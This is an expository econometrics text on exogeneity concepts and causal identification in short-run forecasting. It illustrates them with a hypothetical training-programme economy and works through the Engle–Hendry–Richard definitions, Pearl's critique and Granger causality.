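# Weak exogeneity, conditional correlation and causal identification in short-run forecasting models

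## Using the same regression to predict and to advise

A short-run forecasting model is an equation, or a set of equations, for predicting an economic quantity such as unemployment or inflation a few weeks or months ahead. The forecaster computes the prediction from other variables, called regressors, whose values the forecaster knows or is willing to assume. Exogeneity is the econometric term for the conditions under which someone can take a regressor as given, without asking where its values came from. It has several versions because people use models for different purposes. Taking a regressor as given may be safe for forecasting but badly mislead a government that plans to change that regressor.

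Suppose a forecaster in an employment ministry predicts next month's unemployment from this month's number of places on a training programme for unemployed people. High unemployment has tended to follow months with many places, so the forecaster raises the forecast whenever places go up, which makes the forecasts more accurate. The minister then looks at the equation and asks whether more places would lower unemployment. Read as a causal claim, the equation would mean that training puts people out of work. The forecaster would be wrong to tell the minister that, but would still be right to use the equation for forecasting.

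### Two series and a line

The forecaster has two monthly time series, one of unemployment and one of places. A regression of unemployment on the previous month's places predicts unemployment as a constant plus a coefficient times those places. Least squares, the usual method, picks the constant and coefficient that minimize the sum of the squared errors, where each month's error is the difference between actual and predicted unemployment.

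Econometricians use "error" for two different things, which Pollock distinguishes in the lecture notes *Weak Exogeneity*. A structural regression describes how some part of the economy works, and its error is the combined effect of all the causes left out of the equation. Those causes may or may not be related to the regressor, and it matters a great deal whether they are. In a purely statistical regression, the error is only the difference between the actual and predicted values, which least squares makes uncorrelated with the regressor. A forecaster who finds no correlation between these differences and the number of places has therefore learned nothing about causes.

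Behind the two series stands a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of places and unemployment. Econometricians often call it the data-generating process, though they also use that term for the mechanism that produces the probabilities, and it matters which of the two they mean. Writing x for places and y for the following month's unemployment, anyone can split the joint distribution into two factors:

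f(x, y) = f(y | x) · f(x)

The first factor is the conditional model, the distribution of the outcome given the regressor and, in a time series, the past. The second is the marginal model, the distribution of the regressor given the past. The forecaster's regression line belongs to the conditional model, and many forecasters never write down the marginal one. Pollock points out that the split works equally well in reverse, with places conditional on unemployment. The joint distribution does not determine which variable explains the other, so the analyst has to choose.

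### The training programme in numbers

A small artificial economy makes the forecaster's problem exact. Let x(t) be places in month t and y(t+1) unemployment in the month after. Both are deviations from normal, and it helps to think of both in thousands, so that x(t) = 1 means a thousand more places than usual. Two equations produce the data:

x(t) = u(t) + v(t)

y(t+1) = −0.5 x(t) + 2 u(t) + e(t+1)

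Here u is weakness in the demand for labour. Officials see it and respond by opening places, but the forecaster's model leaves it out. v is every other reason the number of places varies, such as the timing of budgets or a shortage of instructors, and e is everything else that affects unemployment by the next month. The shocks u, v and e are independent of one another and across months, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

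The minister's answer is in the second equation, where the structural coefficient is −0.5. If someone raises the number of places by a thousand and leaves the other causes unchanged, unemployment falls by 500.

The forecaster, who sees only x and y, gets a different number. For normal variables the best prediction of y from x is a straight line, with a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of x:

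var(x) = var(u) + var(v) = 2

cov(x, y) = −0.5 · var(x) + 2 · cov(x, u) = −1 + 2 = 1

slope = 1/2 = +0.5

This slope is the predictive coefficient, which gives the best linear prediction regardless of its causal meaning. It equals the structural coefficient with its sign reversed.

When the forecaster sees a thousand extra places, half of them, on average, reflect weak demand, because u and v contribute equally to the variation in x. The best guess of u is therefore 0.5. That much weakness adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to next month's unemployment and the programme subtracts 0.5, so the forecast rises by 0.5 even though the programme itself reduces unemployment. In effect, the forecaster uses places to gauge labour market conditions that officials can see but the model cannot include.

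Heckman and Pinto (2013), in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, give the general formula. If U is the omitted part of the outcome's equation that is correlated with the regressor x, the least-squares slope converges to the structural coefficient plus cov(x, U)/var(x) as the sample grows. In the training example U is 2u, and the formula gives −0.5 + 2/2 = +0.5. A variable like u, which affects both the regressor and the outcome, is a confounder. A longer series would not help the minister, because it would only make the estimate of +0.5 more precise. Data on u would help, because a regression of unemployment on both places and u would recover −0.5 and 2.

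### Seeing a value and setting it

The forecaster and the minister are asking about different months. The forecaster wants to know about months in which places happen to be a thousand above normal, and in those months demand is usually weak. The minister wants to know about months in which someone has put places at that level whatever the state of demand, and in those months demand is, on average, normal:

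seeing x = 1: expected y = −0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = +0.5

setting x = 1: expected y = −0.5 + 2 × 0 = −0.5

The second line comes from replacing the equation by which officials choose places with x(t) = 1 and keeping everything else, including the distribution of u. Heckman and Pinto call this "fixing" a variable. Conditioning on x uses the distribution of u given x, while fixing x uses the unconditional distribution of u. They note that fixing lies outside standard statistical theory, which has rules for updating beliefs on an observation but none for overriding the process that produced it. The two give the same answer when x is independent of the omitted causes, as it would be if the ministry had chosen the number of places at random.

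Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces the distinction between predicting and advising to a 1943 paper in which the economist Haavelmo asked what the coefficients of an economic model mean. Haavelmo answered by considering "not a problem of passive predictions, but a problem of government planning". Pearl writes the planner's operation as do(x), and defines the structural coefficient as the slope of the expected outcome under do(x). Economists and statisticians were still arguing over what such a coefficient means in 1992. The economist Arthur Goldberger said that it gives the expected outcome "if x were fixed". The statistician Nanny Wermuth objected that it could not mean that, because it differs from the conditional expectation. Pearl thinks both were right, because the coefficient has a meaning but no property of the joint distribution expresses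 it.

The training example bears this out rather starkly. Imagine a second economy with the same variation in places, where no confounder is at work and training really does raise unemployment, perhaps because trainees stop looking for jobs:

y(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + w(t+1)

Let w be normal with variance 3, independent of x and from month to month. In both economies, places have variance 2, unemployment has variance 3.5, and their covariance is 1. Since all the variables are normal, the joint distributions are identical. The forecaster would fit the same line in either economy and predict equally well. The minister should expand the programme in the first economy and cut it in the second, but no amount of data on these two series, collected while officials keep to their habits, could show which economy the country is in.

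For that reason Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, objects to econometricians who define the data-generating process as a joint distribution and expect it to contain everything that policy advice requires. The objection seems right for a distribution that never changes. It is weaker once officials start choosing places differently, because the two economies would then produce different data. The econometric tradition Pearl criticises looks for that kind of evidence.

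Even a relation that fits the data exactly can be a poor guide to policy, as Haavelmo (1944) showed with an example in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*. In it, prices rise in proportion to the amount by which bank lending exceeds saving. A higher interest rate, other things equal, shrinks that excess and so slows inflation. But suppose banks protect themselves by raising the rate in proportion to the excess, and lowering it when lending falls short. The change in prices is then an exact positive multiple of the change in the interest rate. An observer would see prices and interest rates rise together and might conclude that cutting the rate would bring prices down. The relation holds only while the banks keep to this policy, and Haavelmo concluded that it was useless for judging a different one.

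Haavelmo argued that no formal method can determine which equation to use. The choice rests on knowledge, or at least on assumptions, about which relations would still hold if the others changed.

### Why coming first in time is not enough

Officials set this month's places before next month's unemployment occurs, so next month's unemployment cannot have caused this month's places. But an earlier common cause could still affect both, so the timing alone does not make the regression safe to act on. In the structural equation, the forecaster omits 2u(t) + e(t+1), which has a covariance of 2 with x(t) and a correlation of about 0.63.

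Tests of statistical significance do not solve this problem. With ten years of monthly data from the training economy, the coefficient on places would typically be more than four standard errors above zero, which would look like solid evidence that training does harm. The same mistake can arise in tests for Granger causality, which means that the past of one series improves the prediction of another. Researchers often test for it by adding lags of a variable to a model and checking whether they are significant. In *Granger Causality*, Hendry (2017) accepts that such lags may improve forecasts if the world does not change, but warns that the procedure confuses correlations with causes, because a lagged variable can stand in for something the model leaves out.

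Monetary economists had the same argument decades earlier, over whether money drives the business cycle. Tobin, a Yale economist, told a conference that leads and lags are "no evidence about causation whatsoever". He compared the timing patterns in two model economies, one in which money causes nothing and one in which it drives the cycle. Hoover, in *The causal direction between money and prices*, observes that Tobin and his opponent, Milton Friedman, seem to have shared an unstated view that causality depends on what someone could control, not on the order of events. The minister's question about training places is about causality in this sense.

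### Estimating, forecasting and advising

People use a model like the forecaster's for three jobs. The first is estimating a coefficient from the data, ideally without having to model how the regressor came about. The second is forecasting the outcome from known or assumed values of the regressor. This gets harder several months ahead, because by then unemployment may have influenced the number of places. The third is advising someone who intends to change the regressor and needs to know what will stay the same when they do. Hendry links estimating to weak exogeneity, forecasting to strong exogeneity and policy advice to super exogeneity.

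Earlier writers had looked for one list of exogenous variables per model. Koopmans (1950), in *When is an Equation System Complete for Statistical Purposes?*, found that economists used two principles to draw up that list. The departmental principle treats as exogenous whatever lies wholly or partly outside economics, such as weather, population or political events. The causal principle treats as exogenous any variable that influences the rest of the system without being influenced by it. In a model containing only training places and unemployment, places would arguably satisfy both principles, since a ministry's decision is a political event and, in the example, unemployment never affects places. The regression would still give the minister the wrong sign for the effect of places on unemployment.

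In *Exogeneity*, a 1979 working paper, Engle, Hendry and Richard instead defined the word relative to a purpose. A variable is exogenous for a given purpose if one can condition the analysis on it without losing relevant information from the sample. *Econometrica* published the article under the same title in 1983, and its definitions became the standard reference. Pollock remarks that they changed the meaning of the word, since a regressor can now be weakly exogenous in an equation with no structural or behavioural interpretation. The forecaster's line is such an equation. Someone who wants only the predictive coefficient, +0.5, can estimate it while treating places as given.

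## What it means for a regressor to be predetermined or weakly exogenous

Econometricians have two ways to decide whether they may take a regressor as given. The older way is to check which values of the regressor are correlated with the equation's error. Engle, Hendry and Richard introduced the newer way, which is to choose the coefficient of interest and check whether the conditional model contains all the information about it. Many papers now use the name of the newer condition, weak exogeneity, for the older one. The two checks often give the same answer, but a regressor can pass either one and fail the other.

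### Predetermined and strictly exogenous regressors

Take an equation in which this month's places, x(t), help explain next month's unemployment, y(t+1), with an error e(t+1). Places are predetermined if that error is uncorrelated with x(t) and with all earlier values of x. They are strictly exogenous if the error is also uncorrelated with all later values. (Some authors require the error to have a mean of zero given the regressors, which is stricter than zero correlation but amounts to the same thing for normal variables.)

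Unlike a strictly exogenous regressor, a predetermined one can respond to past errors. Suppose unemployment in March is higher than the equation predicted, and officials react by opening more places in April. The March error is then correlated with April's places, though not with February's. Places are predetermined, because nobody could react to the March surprise before it happened, but they are not strictly exogenous.

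An outcome's own past value can be predetermined but never strictly exogenous. Suppose unemployment follows

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + e(t+1)

with errors that are independent from month to month. The regressor y(t) is made up of e(t) and earlier errors, so it is unrelated to e(t+1). But a month later the regressor is y(t+1), which contains e(t+1) by the equation itself. Their covariance equals the variance of the error, and it could be zero only if the equation fitted perfectly. Even the weaker condition depends on the errors being independent. If shocks last for several months, e(t+1) is correlated with e(t), and therefore in general with y(t).

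The same reasoning applies to a vector autoregression, a system in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. Nymoen (2014) points out in the lecture *Exogeneity* that every regressor in such a system is predetermined and none is strictly exogenous. A forecaster who uses last month's unemployment to predict this month's therefore cannot assume that this regressor is strictly exogenous.

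The answer also depends on which error one means. In the training economy, the structural error is correlated with places, so places are not even predetermined in the structural equation. The forecaster's line has a different error:

y(t+1) − 0.5 x(t) = u(t) − v(t) + e(t+1)

The error's covariance with x(t) is 1 − 1 = 0. Since the shocks are independent across months and unemployment never affects places, the error's covariance with places in every other month is also zero. Places are therefore strictly exogenous in the forecaster's equation, though partly by construction.

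Engle and colleagues objected to the older definitions for this reason. Whether an error is uncorrelated with a regressor, they wrote, "may be a matter of construction or may be a testable hypothesis", and definitions based on errors don't distinguish the two cases. They wanted definitions based on the distribution of observable variables. Pollock notes another gap in the conventional definitions, which refer only to an equation and not to what someone wants to learn from it.

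### Engle, Hendry and Richard's definition

They begin with the split of the joint density into a conditional and a marginal model, and give each model its own parameters:

f(x(t), y(t+1) | past) = f(y(t+1) | x(t), past; λ1) · f(x(t) | past; λ2)

Here λ1 stands for all the parameters of the conditional model and λ2 for all those of the marginal model. The analyst then names the parameters of interest, written ψ. The regressor is weakly exogenous for ψ if the analyst can make the split so that two requirements hold:

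- ψ depends on λ1 alone, so anyone who knew λ1 would know ψ.
- λ1 and λ2 are free to vary. Any permissible value of one can occur with any permissible value of the other, so learning λ2 would not rule out any value of λ1.

The reason this works is visible in the likelihood, the probability of the observed data as a function of the parameters. Since the density is a product, its logarithm is a sum:

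log L = log L1(λ1) + log L2(λ2)

If λ1 and λ2 are free to vary independently, the λ1 that maximizes the first term also maximizes the whole sum, whatever the value of λ2. An analyst can therefore estimate λ1, and with it ψ, without specifying a marginal model. A forecaster, for example, would not have to model how a ministry sets its budget.

With two normal variables and no dependence on the past, one can carry out every step. The joint distribution has five parameters: the means μx and μy, the variances σxx and σyy, and the covariance σxy. The conditional model is a straight line, α + βx, with an error variance σ²:

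β = σxy / σxx

α = μy − βμx

σ² = σyy − σxy² / σxx

So λ1 is (α, β, σ²) and λ2 is (μx, σxx). To see whether they are free to vary, one can run the calculation backwards:

μy = α + βμx

σxy = βσxx

σyy = σ² + β²σxx

Any values of α, β and μx, with any positive σ² and σxx, produce a proper normal distribution. The regressor's distribution therefore doesn't restrict the regression line, so x is weakly exogenous for α, β, σ² and anything calculated from them. It is not weakly exogenous for the average level of the outcome, because μy also depends on μx. In a similar dynamic case given by Nymoen, whether a two-variable system settles down after a shock depends on the coefficients of both the conditional and marginal models, so an analyst studying the system's stability cannot ignore the marginal model.

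In the training economy, both means are 0, the variances are 2 and 3.5, and the covariance is 1. This gives λ1 = (0, 0.5, 3) and λ2 = (0, 2). The predictive coefficient is β, so places are weakly exogenous for it, and the forecaster can ignore how officials choose them.

The structural coefficient fails the requirement that it depend on λ1 alone. The two economies with identical joint distributions both have λ1 = (0, 0.5, 3), but the structural coefficient is −0.5 in one and +0.5 in the other, so it cannot be a function of λ1. Nor can it be a function of λ1 and λ2 together, because λ2 is also the same in both.

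Outside knowledge can narrow things down, though not in a way that restores weak exogeneity. Suppose the forecaster learned from some other source that weakness in demand has a variance of 1, raises places one for one, and adds twice its own amount to unemployment. The formula for the bias from omitted causes would then give

structural coefficient = β − 2/σxx = 0.5 − 2/2 = −0.5

which is correct. But σxx belongs to the marginal model. If budgets had been more erratic and places had a variance of 4, the same slope of 0.5 would have implied a structural coefficient of zero. The forecaster would have to study how places vary before telling the minister anything.

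### Two meanings of "weak exogeneity"

Current papers often use "weak exogeneity" for what is here called predetermined. Mikusheva and Sølvsten (2024), in *Linear Regression with Weak Exogeneity*, for example, define it as an error with a mean of zero given the present and past values of the regressors, and describe it as the most used identifying assumption in time series. Their definition involves no parameters of interest and places no conditions on λ1 and λ2. Even so, they credit the 1983 article in *Econometrica* with an early rigorous distinction between weak and strict exogeneity, which makes the two meanings easy to confuse. Readers can usually tell which meaning is intended by checking whether the definition is about an error or about parameters.

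The conditions really are different, as the 1983 article showed with examples in both directions. One is the cobweb model of a farm market, in which growers decide how much to produce by looking at last season's price. Pollock works it through with price p and quantity q, both in logarithms and measured from their averages:

p(t) = βq(t) + ε(t)

q(t) = πp(t−1) + ν(t)

The shocks ε and ν are independent of each other and over time. Quantity is predetermined in the price equation, since growers chose it before this season's price shock. It is not strictly exogenous, because this season's price shock affects next season's planting. If β and π can take any values, quantity is also weakly exogenous for β.

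Now suppose the analyst is sure that the market is stable, meaning that prices return to normal after a shock. Substituting the quantity equation into the price equation gives

p(t) = βπ·p(t−1) + ε(t) + βν(t)

and prices settle down only if βπ lies between −1 and 1. The restriction ties the two models together. If π is 0.8, for instance, β must lie between −1.25 and 1.25, so the way growers behave contains information about the way buyers behave. The parameters are no longer free to vary, and quantity is no longer weakly exogenous for β, though it is as predetermined as before.

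Ignoring the extra information may lose little in practice, because least squares on the price equation still converges to β, and the extra information hardly improves the estimate if it falls well inside the limits. Weak exogeneity is a condition for using all the information, so when it fails, the estimate can be anything from slightly inefficient to wrong in sign.

Nymoen mentions a more damaging case, in which people act on what they expect. Suppose employers plan their hiring around the number of training places they expect next month. The parameter of interest, δ, is the effect of those expectations on unemployment. If places follow x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) plus an unpredictable shock, employers who know this expect 0.8x(t) places next month. A regression of unemployment on x(t) then has a slope of 0.8δ. Places are predetermined in that regression, and a forecaster can use it. But recovering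 δ requires dividing the slope by 0.8, which appears only in the marginal model, the equation for places. Places are therefore not weakly exogenous for δ, and an estimate of δ that ignores the marginal model will be wrong however long the series is.

The example in the other direction has errors that are correlated over time. In terms of the training programme, suppose that officials set places by last month's published unemployment figure, which has just come out as y(t), and that slumps persist:

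y(t+1) = −0.5 x(t) + w(t+1)

w(t+1) = 0.5 w(t) + ε(t+1)

x(t) = y(t) + ν(t)

Let ε and ν be independent of each other and over time, with variances of 0.75 and 0.9. A slump in month t raises y(t) and therefore places, and half of the slump remains in month t+1. The covariance between x(t) and w(t+1) is 0.4, so places are not predetermined. Since places have a variance of 2, a regression of unemployment on places alone has a slope of −0.5 + 0.4/2 = −0.3, and more data would not bring it closer to −0.5.

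But the conditional model includes the past, and the past reveals the slump, because w(t) is equal to y(t) + 0.5x(t−1). Putting this into the first equation gives

y(t+1) = −0.5 x(t) + 0.5 y(t) + 0.25 x(t−1) + ε(t+1)

where the remaining error is unrelated to every regressor. A regression with these lags converges to the right coefficient, −0.5. If the analyst places no restriction, such as stability, that links the ministry's behaviour to the rest, places are weakly exogenous for −0.5 even though they are not predetermined in the equation the analyst started from.

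Here weak exogeneity holds for a structural coefficient, unlike in the original training economy. In both economies, weak demand raises training places and unemployment together. Here the forecaster can reconstruct last month's slump from published figures, whereas in the original economy officials responded to something that never appeared in the data. Adding lags removes the first kind of confounding but not the second.

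### Pearl's objection about parameters

The definition turns on which parameters belong to which model, and the same distribution can be written in terms of many different sets of parameters. Pearl argues that this makes the concept dangerously dependent on notation. The argument uses two variables that can each take only two values. Suppose, for example, that places and unemployment are each either high or low, with these probabilities:

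| | Unemployment high | Unemployment low |
|---|---|---|
| Places high | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Places low | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If the four probabilities in the table are the parameters, the marginal probability of high places is 0.3 + 0.2, and the conditional probability of high unemployment when places are high is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2). The marginal and conditional models then share parameters, which would suggest that places are not exogenous for anything. But the same distribution can be described by a 0.5 probability of high places and a probability of high unemployment that is 0.6 when places are high and 0.4 when they are low. With these three numbers as the parameters, the models share none, and places would seem to be exogenous for everything. Pearl finds it inconceivable that a concept so important for estimation and decisions should depend on the choice of parameters.

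The example is a fair criticism of its immediate target, a sentence in William Greene's widely used textbook that defines a variable as exogenous if the conditional model's parameters do not appear in the marginal one. It is a much weaker criticism of the 1983 definition, which requires only that some way of writing the parameters meet its conditions, as the three-number description does. More importantly, exogeneity in the 1983 sense is always relative to parameters of interest. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of high unemployment when places are high with the odds when they are low, is (0.6/0.4)/(0.4/0.6) = 2.25. It depends only on the conditional probabilities, so places are weakly exogenous for it. The overall share of months with high unemployment also depends on how often places are high, so places are not weakly exogenous for it. Both conclusions hold however the distribution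 is written.

Pearl ends up close to this position. The draft proposes that x is exogenous for a quantity if any two joint distributions with the same conditional model also imply the same value of that quantity. This is the requirement that ψ depend on λ1 alone, stated without parameters. It omits the requirement of free variation, so the stable cobweb market would pass Pearl's test but fail the 1983 one.

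Pearl's other complaint, that the 1983 definition does not distinguish structural parameters from purely statistical ones, has more force. In the training example, the definition gave the right answer for the structural coefficient only because the example came with its equations, which showed that two economies with the same λ1 could have different effects. An analyst who had only the joint distribution, and assumed that the effect of training was the slope β, would wrongly conclude that places were weakly exogenous for that effect, and nothing in the definition would reveal the mistake.

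### Least squares with many predetermined regressors

Textbooks usually treat least squares with predetermined regressors as safe in large samples, apart from a small bias that disappears quickly as the sample grows. Mikusheva and Sølvsten show that least squares can fail badly when there are many regressors, even if all the series are stationary and the feedback lasts only one period.

To separate one regressor's influence from that of the others, least squares removes the part of that regressor that the others can account for and relates what is left to the outcome. The removal uses the whole sample, so the cleaned value for March depends partly on the original values for every other month, including April. If April's value responded to the March error, the cleaned value for March contains some of that error. The cleaned regressor is therefore correlated with the current error even though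 the original was not.

Even in a regression with a constant and one other regressor, removing the constant can leave the regressor slightly correlated with the error. Removing it means subtracting the regressor's average over the whole sample, which includes next month's value, and that value contains a bit of this month's error. The effect is only about 1/T, where T is the number of periods, so it soon fades as the sample grows.

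With more regressors it adds up. Mikusheva and Sølvsten first work out the case in which only one regressor responds to the outcome's error, rising by a times that error in the next period. Least squares computes its coefficient as a ratio, and the numerator of the estimation error has the expected value

a · σ² · ΣM(t, t−1)

where σ² is the variance of the error and M(t, t−1) is the weight of the regressor's value in period t within its cleaned value for period t−1. The sum of these weights is roughly −ρK, where K is the number of regressors and ρ is their average correlation from one period to the next. The denominator grows in proportion to T, so the size of the bias is roughly proportional to ρK/T. If the number of regressors grows in step with the sample, the bias never disappears and least squares is inconsistent.

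Mikusheva and Sølvsten simulated 200 periods of data with strongly autocorrelated regressors and sizeable feedback. With 20 regressors, the bias was already about as large as the estimate's standard deviation. When they increased the sample to 800 periods and kept the ratio of regressors to periods the same, the standard deviation halved but the bias did not change, so the estimates clustered more tightly around a wrong value.

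They also checked whether real economic data have enough feedback for this to matter. They drew regressions at random from 108 quarterly US indicators covering 1964 to 2013, and simulated data that imitated each regression's feedback and movement over time. In a typical regression, the bias was half a standard deviation with 25 regressors and about one standard deviation with 50. These figures are for the combination of coefficients that the feedback affects most, and most other combinations have very little bias. In the actual data, the share of individual coefficients that differed significantly between least squares and a corrected estimator fell from 21 percent with 5 regressors to 6 percent with 100, though the number of such coefficients rose from about one to about six.

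An instrument is normally a variable that is related to the regressor but not to the error. To correct the bias of least squares, Mikusheva and Sølvsten deliberately use an instrument that is correlated with the error, namely the regressor minus a fraction of its own next value. They choose the fraction so that the bias from this instrument cancels the bias of least squares. The correction hardly changed the standard deviation in their simulations. They also suggest a warning sign that can be computed from the regressors alone, which is the absolute value of the sum of the weights divided by the number of periods. Researchers should worry when it exceeds 5 to 10 percent.

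This bias is a minor concern in a regression with ten years of monthly data, a constant and one regressor, but it matters with 50 lagged indicators and 200 quarters of data, at least for interpreting individual coefficients. Weak exogeneity in the 1983 sense does not rule it out, because that concept is about which model contains the information about a coefficient, not whether least squares is unbiased.

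### How the conditions rank

The number of competing definitions keeps growing, partly because econometricians disagree about whether to state them for the error itself or for the new shock that enters the error each period. Moriya and Noda (2026), in *Finite-Sample Properties of Model Specification Tests for Multivariate Dynamic Regression Models*, put several of these definitions into one framework. They treat the regressors and the errors as a joint system in which each may depend on past values of both, and they rank three conditions by the kinds of influence each allows.

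| Condition | Past errors may affect regressors | Past regressors may affect errors | Guarantees that least squares is consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-diagonal | No | No | Yes |
| GLS-exogeneity | Yes | No | No |
| Error-block-diagonal | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition in the table is weaker than the one above it. The block-diagonal condition is equivalent to strict exogeneity. Being predetermined, which Moriya and Noda call "present-and-past exogeneity", has no fixed place in the ranking. A regressor that responds to last month's error satisfies GLS-exogeneity whether or not the errors persist, but it is predetermined only if they do not. The persistent slump is a case where they do. A regressor is strictly exogenous if and only if it is predetermined and free of feedback from past errors.

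Moriya and Noda use "pre-determined" differently, for a regressor that is uncorrelated with future new shocks to the error. Places in the persistent slump meet that condition, although they are correlated with the error itself. In this framework, the condition is equivalent to the weakest one in the table. Least squares only requires each regressor to be uncorrelated with the same period's error, which the two weaker conditions do not guarantee. Their proposed estimator remains consistent under each of the three conditions.

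The ranking depends on Moriya and Noda's assumption that new shocks to the regressors are independent of new shocks to the errors. The original training economy violates this assumption because weak demand raises places and the structural error at the same time. The framework is therefore useful for problems of feedback and persistence, but does not extend to a confounder that affects the regressors and the errors simultaneously.

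### What the data can test

Feedback is the easiest part to test. If a Granger causality test shows that past unemployment helps predict places, then places are not strictly exogenous. Mikusheva and Sølvsten interpret their results as rejecting "no feedback" in almost all the regressions they drew from the American data. A researcher can also check whether a regression's residuals are correlated over time. If they are, lagged outcomes may not be predetermined.

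Weak exogeneity is harder to test because it depends on which parameters interest the analyst. Nymoen notes that if these are the parameters of the conditional model and the series are stationary, weak exogeneity follows from how the analyst sets up the model. The forecaster's line meets both conditions, so there is nothing to test.

To test weak exogeneity for a structural coefficient, econometricians often use the Durbin–Wu–Hausman test, which compares the least squares estimate with one based on an instrument. In a simple version described by Nymoen, the researcher estimates a marginal model that predicts the regressor from the instrument, then adds its residuals to the original regression. If the residuals have a significant coefficient, the marginal model contains information about the structural coefficient, and weak exogeneity fails.

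In the training economy, suppose the ministry has records of the supply of instructors, s(t). It accounts for half the variance of v, the part of places that has nothing to do with demand. Predicting places from s leaves the residual x(t) − s(t), which contains the weakness in demand. Adding that residual to the forecaster's regression gives the following predictions in the two economies that no amount of data on places and unemployment could tell apart:

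training lowers unemployment: −0.5 x(t) + 1.33 [x(t) − s(t)]

training raises unemployment: +0.5 x(t) + 0 · [x(t) − s(t)]

With enough data, the test would reject weak exogeneity only in the economy with the confounder, and the coefficient on places would be the structural one in both economies. But this works only if the supply of instructors is unrelated to demand and affects unemployment through places alone. Instructors may well be easier to hire in a slump, when other employers are laying people off. Their supply would then be confounded in the same way as places, and the ministry could not detect the problem from the data with only one instrument.

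## Forecasting one step and several steps ahead with given regressors

Even a good conditional model needs values for its regressors to produce a forecast. The forecaster often already has these values when forecasting next month, but not when forecasting several months ahead. Taking the future values as given requires a condition stronger than weak exogeneity, because the regressors may respond to the outcome in the meantime.

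### One month ahead

Take a version of the training economy in which officials react to published unemployment. At the start of month t, the ministry sees last month's unemployment, y(t−1), and fixes the number of places, x(t). Unemployment at the end of the month is y(t):

y(t) = 0.5 y(t−1) + 0.5 x(t) + e(t)

x(t) = 0.6 y(t−1) + v(t)

The shocks e and v are independent of each other and over time, and both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. All variables are again in thousands and measured from their normal levels. The 0.5 on places is a predictive coefficient.

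Suppose unemployment in month T was 12, and the ministry has just fixed places for month T+1 at 8. The forecast for the end of that month is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 8 = 10. Its error will be e(T+1), which nobody can predict from these data.

This calculation did not use the 0.6. If officials reacted twice as strongly to unemployment, or not at all, the forecast would still be 10 with the same 12 and 8. The forecaster does not need the 0.6 to estimate the unemployment equation either, because places are weakly exogenous for its coefficients. Later places will respond to this month's unemployment, but a forecast that stops at this month does not use them.

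### Two months ahead

The forecast for month T+2 requires x(T+2), which the ministry will fix after seeing unemployment in month T+1. If that turns out to be 10, as forecast, officials will on average open 0.6 × 10 = 6 thousand extra places. The forecast is then

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8

A forecaster who instead assumed that places would return to their normal level would put in x = 0 and get 5. The equation and its coefficients are the same, but the forecast is too low by 3 because it leaves out the ministry's habits.

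The gap persists. Putting the places equation into the unemployment equation gives

y(t) = 0.8 y(t−1) + 0.5 v(t) + e(t)

so with feedback unemployment loses a fifth of its distance from normal each month. A forecaster who holds places at their normal level would expect it to lose half. By month T+6 the two forecasts are 3.3 and 0.3, and the second forecaster will have announced the end of a slump that is still going on.

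### Granger causality and strong exogeneity

In this economy unemployment Granger-causes places, meaning that past unemployment improves the prediction of places beyond what their own past and the rest of the forecaster's information can do. It does so because the best prediction of x(t) is 0.6 y(t−1).

Places do not Granger-cause unemployment, even though they appear in its equation. The best prediction from past data is 0.8 y(t−1), and earlier numbers of places do not improve it. Places help predict unemployment only within the same month, and the definition of Granger causality uses only past values. A Granger test would therefore not detect the effect even if the 0.5 were a structural coefficient and training raised unemployment.

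Clive Granger introduced the concept in 1969 and in 1977 suggested a more modest term for such series, "temporally related". Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive Granger*, give "predictability" as another name for the idea. They also report that Granger, who had meant it as a test of real forecasts, was disappointed that researchers mostly tested it on the data they had used to fit their models. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, argue that such tests should rest mainly on forecasts for periods outside the estimation sample. They could not reject the hypothesis that advertising does not help predict total consumption, but found some evidence that consumption helps predict advertising. A forecaster of consumption who took future advertising budgets as given would then have the same problem as the forecaster of unemployment.

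Engle and colleagues call a regressor strongly exogenous if it is weakly exogenous for the parameters of interest and the outcome does not Granger-cause it. The reason for the second requirement shows up when one writes out the probabilities for two months. Let y1 and y2 be unemployment in months T+1 and T+2, and x2 places in month T+2. Everything is also conditional on what the forecaster knows at the start of month T+1, including that month's places. Then

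f(y1, y2 | x2) = f(y1) · f(y2 | y1, x2) · [f(x2 | y1) / f(x2)]

The first two factors are the conditional model, applied once for each month. If unemployment does not help predict places, f(x2 | y1) equals f(x2) and the ratio in brackets is 1. The forecaster can then run the conditional model forward month by month along any path of places, treating it as known in advance. If no path is available, the forecaster can predict places from their own past without considering how they respond to unemployment.

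In the original training economy, past unemployment does not help predict places. Places are strongly exogenous there for the predictive coefficient of +0.5, so the forecaster could take a whole year's schedule of places as given.

Testing for feedback takes some care when there are more than two variables. Suppose unemployment raises next month's training budget, b, and the budget raises places one month later:

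b(t) = 0.4 y(t−1) + shock

x(t) = 0.5 b(t−1) + shock

A forecaster who knows the budget cannot predict next month's places any better by adding unemployment, so a standard test would find no Granger causality. But a thousand more unemployed people today still mean 0.5 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 200 more places in two months. If the forecaster left out the budget, unemployment two months earlier would help predict places, and the test would find Granger causality. Hendry and Teräsvirta warn more generally that adding variables can reverse the conclusion of a Granger test. For forecasts beyond one month, the safe approach is to test whether unemployment helps predict places and the budget jointly.

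### Knowing a future regressor

When the forecast variable feeds back into the regressor, simply putting the regressor's actual future value into the equation can still produce a wrong forecast.

This can happen whenever one series comes out sooner than another. A ministry knows its own training places immediately, while the unemployment figures may take weeks to appear. Suppose the forecaster learns that places in month T+2 are 8, when the expected number was 6, and still has no figure for unemployment in month T+1. Putting the 8 into the equation gives

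0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9

But officials have presumably seen something. The surprise of 2 in places is made up of 0.6 e(T+1), the ministry's response to a surprise in unemployment, and v(T+2), its other reasons. The variance of the sum is 0.36 + 1 = 1.36, and its covariance with e(T+1) is 0.6. The best guess of the surprise in unemployment is therefore

(0.6 / 1.36) × 2 = 0.88

so the forecaster should raise the estimate for month T+1 from 10 to 10.88. Half of that increase carries over to the next month:

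0.5 × 10.88 + 0.5 × 8 = 9.44

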